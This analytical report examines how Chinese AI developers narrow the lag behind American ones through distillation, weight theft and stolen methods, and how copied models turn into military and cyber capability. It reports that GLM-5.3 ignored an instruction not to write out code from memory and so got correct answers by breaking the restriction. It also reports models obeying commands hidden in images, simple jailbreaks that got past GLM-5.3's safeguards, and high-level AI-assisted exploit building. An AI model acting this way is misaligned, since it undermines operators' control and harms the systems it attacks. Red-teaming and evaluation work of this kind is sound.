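Losing foreign computers could delay Moonshot by six months or more, several times the one- or two-month delay that the safeguards seem to have caused Z.ai. This compares a forecast for one company with a partial explanation for another, but it fits Epoch AI's view that computing matters more than anything a follower can copy. The two measures also reinforce each other, because a company with fewer chips has more use for answers from American models just as they become harder to get.

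The rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was already late in November, because data centres that were serving Chinese companies before 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. After that, the companies will be short of both foreign computers and answers from American models, and it will be much harder to tell which shortage delayed a model.

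## What would stolen weights or secret methods give a follower?

Stolen weights would give a follower the leader's model at once, if it had enough chips to run it. That could eliminate a seven-month lag, but the lag would start growing again as soon as the leader improved its model. Stolen methods would take longer to use, but they could help with every model the follower trained afterwards. As of early December 2026, no foreign state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading American model.

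### Finished models and the methods behind them

A study of weight theft by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took the equivalent of thousands of chips running for a year and cost $78 million. A thief would avoid that training, but to run the model would still need chips and the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations in which the weights are used. RAND thinks a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

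A thief would also get more than a paying customer does. The company could not monitor the thief's use, refuse requests or cut off access, and the thief could retrain the model for other purposes. The thief could distil the model using its full output probabilities and hidden reasoning, which companies keep from customers.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a company train a better model with the same computing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up study for RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. People rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. A state that had stolen this method before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful, though the theft would not have given it a model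 to run.

A stolen method, like a published one, is of little use to a state that can't train its own models, though that state could sell the method to another that can.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give an advantage for only weeks before someone else discovers or surpasses them, while others might give one for years.

The two kinds of theft overlap, because weights reveal some of the methods behind them. A follower could also steal both and run the leader's model while training its own.

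### What a stolen method is worth in months

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stealing methods could "compress years of AI progress", but their figures suggest a smaller gain for a follower that is already close. They report that better methods have made training about three times as efficient each year, while the computing used for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so effective computing has grown about fifteenfold a year.

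By the formula used for distillation, a method that cuts the computing a follower needs by a factor of s saves the follower 12 × log s / log 15 months. A year of the leader's improvements in method, a factor of three, would save about five months, and a method that doubled efficiency would save three. To save two years, a follower would have to steal nearly five years' worth of methods that it did not already have. The best Chinese companies are far less than five years behind in their methods.

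This treats every method as a substitute for chips, which will be wrong for some. Human feedback changed what people could do with a model, and perhaps no reasonable amount of extra computing would have had the same effect. The threefold figure also comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and efficiency may have improved at a different rate since.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think valuable methods are often easy to pass on. Participants in their workshop said that even the idea behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call. But building a working system takes more than the idea, as the British laboratories that failed to build a laser from published papers found. According to the same study, a complete training system can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Only one of its twenty experts specialised in AI research, so it is better evidence on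 how secrets leak than on how quickly a competitor could use them.

### The theft from Google

The best documented theft from a leading AI company was of computing technology. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The Justice Department's list of stolen secrets does not include any model's weights.

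While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. In a November 2023 document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan mentioned its experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and wrote "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding downloaded the files to his own computer that December and resigned less than two weeks later. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024.

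Ding's theft probably saved China very little time. The Justice Department describes his pitches to investors but doesn't mention any computer he built. The software secrets might have helped a company get more from chips it already owned. But the chip designs would have been hard to use because China has difficulty manufacturing such advanced chips.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, after the copying.

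On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. Financial loss normally has a large effect on the range in American theft cases, so such a low range suggests that prosecutors had not established much loss to Google. Google's loss doesn't measure how much a follower gained, but the low range fits the lack of any sign that Zhisuan had used the files.

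The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme that had funded it, and on three related entities. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's claim that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, which leaves open whether it benefited. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

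A theft of hacking tools shows more directly how an insider can take a finished product. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight software exploits from the American defence contractor that employed him. The department imposed sanctions on a Russian broker in connection with the theft. Each exploit relied on a flaw the software's maker had not yet fixed. A thief can use such a tool, like a set of weights, without knowing how it was developed. Both lose value with time, and an exploit does so when the software's maker fixes the flaw.

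### Leaked weights

RAND counted one leak, and arguably two, of the weights of one of the most capable models of the time before mid-2024. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French company, confirmed the leak of a model said to approach GPT-4. Neither leak seems to have involved a foreign government. The Llama leak probably saved followers little time, because Meta let the public download the model's successor four months later.

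No theft by a state has been confirmed since then, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. Klaus Fuchs confessed four and a half years after describing the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the public didn't learn about Theodore Hall's spying for half a century. A company might not notice a theft, and a government that knew about one might keep quiet to protect its sources.

The performance of Chinese models is slightly better evidence. If a Chinese company had released a stolen frontier model as its own, China's lag would have suddenly dropped to almost nothing, but even Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index. An intelligence service could still run a stolen model in secret, without it appearing in any public ranking.

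### How well the companies guard them

RAND defined five levels of security for model weights, based on which attackers each level could probably stop. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. Level 5 is for the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND said in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

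Part of the difficulty is commercial. A company that sells access to a model must run it on computers that customers can reach, while level 5 would keep all other copies of the weights on an isolated network. The stricter levels also slow research. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed more deeply about the highest levels. At the extremes, some thought level 3 would be enough against anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

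The 2026 follow-up concludes that methods are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep the weights on a few guarded machines, but its methods are also in documents, messages and the heads of everyone who works with them. The experts thought people were a weak point against every kind of attacker, including employees who talk too freely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that fewer people know all of it. General Groves did the same in the Manhattan Project, but Fuchs still knew enough to describe the whole bomb.

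They believe many AI companies may already meet the first two levels for protecting methods. A security-conscious company could reach the third, since defence contractors already do much of what it requires. The fourth and fifth would restrict researchers' travel and communication, and might need government help.

Neither study rates a particular company, and the follow-up's workshop took place in May 2025, more than a year before publication. Ding's case is direct evidence about one company, Google. He copied its files for about a year, which suggests that Google did not reliably stop dishonest employees in 2022 and 2023. Google may have improved since, and it may have guarded its weights better than its documents.

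### How many copies a thief could run

A follower's chips limit how much use it can make of stolen weights. The chips must first hold the model in memory, so

copies = number of chips × memory per chip ÷ size of the model.

RAND put the size of GPT-4's weights in the terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). The planned Chinese model GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, which would take up 3 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need at least 38 chips, or in practice 40, because the chips usually come in servers of eight. A data centre with 750 H100s, the threshold in the American rule of November 2026, could therefore hold 18 copies.

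Each copy can serve many users at once. RAND estimated that running a frontier model in 2024 cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. It also gives this as $0.0065 per word, which must mean per thousand words, since four tokens make about three words. If we assume an H100 rents for $2 an hour, it must produce at least 400,000 tokens an hour, or 111 a second, to match RAND's estimate. The 750 chips would then produce about 83,000 tokens a second, enough to run roughly 1,700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) if each writes 50 tokens a second without a break. With 100,000 chips, the follower could run about 220,000 agents.

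These figures are rough, because a larger model than those of 2024 would run more slowly on the same chips, while newer chips and better software would speed it up. The comparison with training is much clearer. The same 750 chips would need perhaps six months to train a model like DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025. Stolen weights would let a follower with those chips run a frontier model that it could never have trained on them.

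### How the lag grows back

The following example uses invented numbers. A follower that is seven months behind steals the weights of the leader's newest model, so its lag falls to zero. It now has nothing better to copy and must improve the model through its own research, at 0.6 of the leader's pace. After ten months, the leader has made ten months of progress and the follower six, so the follower is four months behind. In general, if the follower works at a fraction p of the leader's pace, then after t months

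lag = (1 − p) × t.

With p at 0.6, the lag is back to seven months after 17.5 months. The table gives the time for other paces.

| Follower's pace after the theft, as a fraction of the leader's | Months until the lag is seven again |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 17.5 |
| 0.8 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 70 |
| 1 | never |

The first row describes a country that has chips but no company able to improve the model. It would lose the benefit of the stolen weights in seven months. A follower that could improve the model would do better. If it had also stolen the leader's methods, its pace might rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and the benefit would last twice as long. Similarly, Soviet machinery gave Chinese steel plants a lasting advantage only where Soviet experts had also trained the workers.

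Nobody knows what the right fraction is for China. Chinese companies have kept pace so far partly by copying, which they could not do at the frontier. A company that stole a frontier model but could only afford to train models seven months behind the frontier would gain nothing by training a new one from scratch, because the stolen model would be better. It would have to build on the stolen weights, and there may be a limit to how far it could improve them.

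Without the theft, the follower in the example would have stayed seven months behind. The theft therefore saves it seven months at first, but the saving falls to zero by 17.5 months and averages three and a half months over that period. The formula also implies that after 17.5 months the follower would be worse off than if it had stolen nothing, which is unrealistic because a follower that falls behind can start copying again.

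If the follower's pace instead rises steadily with the lag, from 0.6 of the leader's at the frontier to the leader's own pace at seven months behind, the lag t months after the theft is 7 × (1 − e^(−t/17.5)) months. It reaches 4.4 months after 17.5 months and about six after three years, and it never quite returns to seven. The theft still loses most of its value within three years, but more gradually.

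A spy who kept access to the company could shorten the lag much more. If the follower stole the newest weights every six months and moved at 0.6 of the leader's pace in between, it would never be more than 2.4 months behind.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The example assumes that the leader advances at a steady pace. If AI models become able to do much of the work of improving AI, a stolen model would also speed up the follower's research, and a well-timed theft could save much more time.

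Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader builds a model that triples the pace of its research. The leader doesn't sell access, so other companies can't copy the model's answers. The follower is seven months of ordinary progress behind and moves at 0.6 of the ordinary pace, so it needs nearly 12 months to build an equal model, which then triples the follower's pace too.

In its first six months with the new model, the leader makes progress that would ordinarily take 18 months. The follower needs ten months to make the same progress once it has its own equal model, so it reaches the leader's six-month position nearly 22 months after the leader's breakthrough. If it steals the weights at six months, it saves nearly 16 months, more than twice the most it could have saved in the first example. The saving also lasts, because the follower would later have moved at the same pace without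 the theft.

A follower short of chips can run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments, so a stolen model would speed up its research less. Suppose the model makes its work only 50% faster instead of tripling its speed. The theft then saves nearly 26 months, because the follower would have been so slow alone. But the leader also pulls away faster, and after ten months the lag is back to seven.

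The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, China steals the weights of the leading American company's model early in 2027 and uses them to speed up its own AI research, but it remains behind because it has less computing power. Critics think the scenario's dates are much too early and doubt that AI researchers could speed up progress so much while the number of chips for experiments grew slowly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a companion forecast on security but do not themselves estimate the effect of any particular theft.

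The scenario is a forecast, and the theft it describes is still a few months away. Its argument depends mainly on how much AI speeds up research at a company with plenty of chips, and how much smaller the speed-up is at a company with few. If the speed-up is small everywhere, the first example is the better guide, and a theft saves the follower a few months. If it is large, the date of the theft matters more than the lag beforehand, because a model stolen just before the speed-up would be worth far less than one stolen six months into it.

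## Does a copied AI model become military power?

Publication, distillation and theft can each get a follower a better model sooner, but its armed forces still have to put it into use. They can probably do that within weeks in cyber operations, so getting a model months earlier also lets them use it in the field months earlier. Building a model into weapons and command systems takes much longer, and the public evidence that Chinese forces use copied models in such systems consists mostly of research papers.

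### What an army needs besides the model

A copied model needs computers to run on, and stolen weights come without chips. A drone or warship also has no room for a rack of servers and may lose its radio link to servers on land. Distillation helps because it can produce a smaller model. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reviews dozens of Chinese papers. In one, an engineer at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group shrank a large security model to fit the processors inside street cameras. Smaller models are usually less capable, as DeepSeek found with the versions it distilled from R1.

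An army also needs data that AI companies don't have, such as recordings from its own radars and reports on enemy ship movements, and copying a commercial model doesn't supply it. Stealing the American military's data would help only in part, because much of it comes from American sensors and describes American procedures. Having the weights does make it easier for an army to use its own secret data, because it can run the model on its own machines instead of sending the data to an American company, as it would have to with a rented American model.

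Engineers then have to connect the model to the army's radios, sensors, maps and weapons. These differ between countries, so a follower must do this work itself unless it copies the leader's whole system, as Tupolev's engineers did with the B-29.

A military that copies a model also has to test it again, because the developer tested it for ordinary customers. Cheung describes an experiment in which researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships. OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly followed the commands. An army that linked such a model to its reconnaissance drones would have to find that weakness before the enemy did.

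A model may also fail to follow its own side's instructions. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular told Z.ai's model not to write out code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and got the right answers that way. Irregular advised organisations to check how reliably such models follow restrictions before giving them more freedom. A follower can use the leader's published tests, but it still has to run them on its own equipment.

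Finally, soldiers have to learn to use the system. A willing donor can speed this up by sending instructors, as the Soviet Union did for China's anti-aircraft missile crews, but a country that steals a model's weights gets no such help. Many soldiers will already have used a commercial chatbot, though, whereas the Chinese crews had no earlier experience with missiles. Learning when to distrust the model's answers will probably take longer than learning to ask it questions.

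### Years of adoption against months of lag

If all this takes years, a lag of seven months in models might seem hardly to matter. But suppose the leader has a new model in month 0 and the follower has its equal in month 7, and each army then needs 36 months to put it into service. The leader's forces have it in month 36 and the follower's in month 43. The lag is still seven months, and a theft that gave the follower the model in month 0 would eliminate it. In general, if adoption takes the leader a months and the follower b months, then

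lag in the field = lag in the model + b − a.

If the follower took 29 months to adopt the model instead of 36, it would draw level without any theft. If it took 60 months, it would be 31 months behind, and stealing the model would reduce that only to 24. Slow adoption doesn't cancel the seven months saved by theft, but it can make the gap between the two armies much larger than the lag between their AI companies.

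The formula assumes that an army waits for the new model before it starts work. The army could instead build and test the system around an older model and swap in the new one later. Soviet designers did something similar with the MiG-15. It reached squadrons quickly partly because they could fly it with bought engines while factories learned to copy them. In the example, if the rest of the system won't be ready until month 36, getting the model in month 0 instead of month 7 saves no time.

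After that, the army can install each new model once it has been tested, so a lag in models becomes a lag in arms. The model is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck for an army's first AI system, but could easily be the bottleneck for upgrades.

China doesn't publish how long its forces take to adopt an AI model. The magnetron is a rough guide to how much longer adoption can take than copying, since American squadrons waited far longer for factory-made radar than Bell Laboratories took to copy the tube. Software should spread faster because a file costs almost nothing to duplicate, but that doesn't shorten the time needed to test a model or train troops to use it.

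### Chinese military use of distilled and open models

The Chinese army can use DeepSeek's models instead of copying an American model itself, and so benefit from whatever DeepSeek saved through distillation. Cheung cites a test by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest that both companies trained on the outputs of American models, although the models could also have learned them from conversations with American chatbots, which are common on the public internet.

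According to CNAS, China's security apparatus has adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for military modernisation and mass surveillance. The most specific example CNAS gives is Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. Propaganda is a plausible early use because it needs fluent writing and hardly any connection to weapons. But the work with the firm could be a trial, a contract or a system in daily use, so the example doesn't establish what the unit can now do.

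Cheung's military examples are experiments and proposals. Members of a PLA unit that may belong to the Rocket Force distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code, and reported no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision. Researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight answers to each question from an OpenAI model, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and said this greatly improved their own model. A survey by the Army Engineering University proposed using distillation to turn methods for breaking through a model's safeguards into small, fast attack tools.

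These papers are good evidence that Chinese military researchers know how to distil models and have done it with American ones, but poor evidence that any resulting system is in service. Cheung also says another institute of the China Electronics Technology Group has built tools for collecting intelligence and tracing cyberattacks, but the paper he cites appears from its title to be a survey of what language models can do in that field.

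Some of his other citations are unreliable. Three of his notes cite the wrong papers, apparently because they were mixed up. He also presents a study from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to conceal where a model came from, but its title describes a way of planting a hidden flaw in a model that several parties train together.

The papers may also understate what the PLA can do. Cheung assumes that one to two years pass between an experiment and its publication, so the papers describe work on the American models of 2023 and 2024. He treats them as a minimum estimate of the PLA's abilities. An army is least likely to publish the uses that work best.

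### How good the open models are at hacking

Turning an AI model into a weapon takes fewer steps in cyber operations than in other military uses, because the model writes code and commands that act directly on the target's computers and the people using it are already programmers. Cyber operations also don't need many chips. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, and estimates $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

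On 23 July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test of Moonshot's model. One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model scores points for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working exploit. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

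The other part was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. Military networks should be harder to attack, and gaining initial access is often the difficult part.

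The Decoder suggests that K3 did badly because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would teach a student model little about hacking. That is a reasonable guess about K3, but it doesn't fit GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai, which the US government also accuses of distillation. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar to an American model from February 2026 on cyber tasks, but only to one from December 2025 overall. If blocked answers were a serious obstacle, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind on hacking than overall. K3 may have done badly because Moonshot put its effort elsewhere.

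Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model's ability to write exploits had more than doubled from GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 and its own Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about six months after Anthropic's employees could first use it.

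GLM-5.3 did less well at carrying out a whole operation. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten different scenarios in a separate test. The first closed model in which Irregular saw this kind of progress was GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3.

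The table collects the estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks.

| Estimate by | Open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Several cyber tests | 4 |
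| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Several cyber tests | About 4 |
| Barry, at Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Combined cyber index | 6 to 7 |

AISI put the gap at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so it has since narrowed. Followers also seem to be closer on short tasks, such as writing one exploit, than on long attacks that need planning. AISI considers its long simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it lacks persistence.

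Some of these scores may be higher because the models remembered code from training. In a different Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in public code, and remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so this doesn't necessarily favour the follower. But a model that relies on memory will do worse against private military software.

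For a newer test that avoided this problem, the Israeli company A Security built fresh web applications and planted flaws in them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the company reported on 23 November that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, the same as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the other closed models found fewer. The result is impressive for the open models, but A Security tested no Anthropic model, and each model worked inside the company's own attack software.

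DeepSeek's model also strayed from its assigned lead at least 4.5 per cent of the time. A criminal might not care, but an intelligence service whose model strays into the wrong network can expose an operation or damage a neutral country's computers.

### How soon people use a new model

During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company's defenders ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 traces the attackers had left, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). They turned to the model, which had been out for about a month, after safeguards on American models got in their way. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* reports that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models the same summer to win a three-month contest to find holes in the live networks of governments, banks and airlines. Both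 companies put the models to use without years of delay, though armies have more rules to satisfy.

Hackers can also use the leader's model without copying it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it strongly suspected of working for the Chinese government had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against companies and government agencies. Anthropic could close their accounts, but nobody can withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded.

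Built-in safeguards would not stop a state either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic sells closed models and gains from showing that open ones are dangerous, but AISI had also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of earlier open models.

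An attack can also be cheap. Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two flaws, one recently disclosed in Chrome. According to Kumari, the model combined them into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computer work and 20 minutes of human attention. At that price, even a state with few advanced chips could run many such attempts at once.

A few months matter in cyber operations because defenders can use them to find and fix flaws. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after that work began. If a foreign service had stolen Mythos Preview's weights in April, it could have searched for the same flaws at the same time, and the defenders would have lost their head start. The value of that head start depends on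 how many flaws they had fixed by August, since finding a flaw is faster than getting every user to install the repair.

CNAS forecasts that models as good as Mythos will help Chinese groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has hidden itself in American critical infrastructure, break in faster and with less risk of detection. But such groups already employ people who can write exploits without AI. A copied model would let them attack more targets at once, which would matter most at the start of a war. They would still have to choose the right targets beforehand and keep their access hidden, sometimes for years, and a better model wouldn't obviously shorten that preparation.
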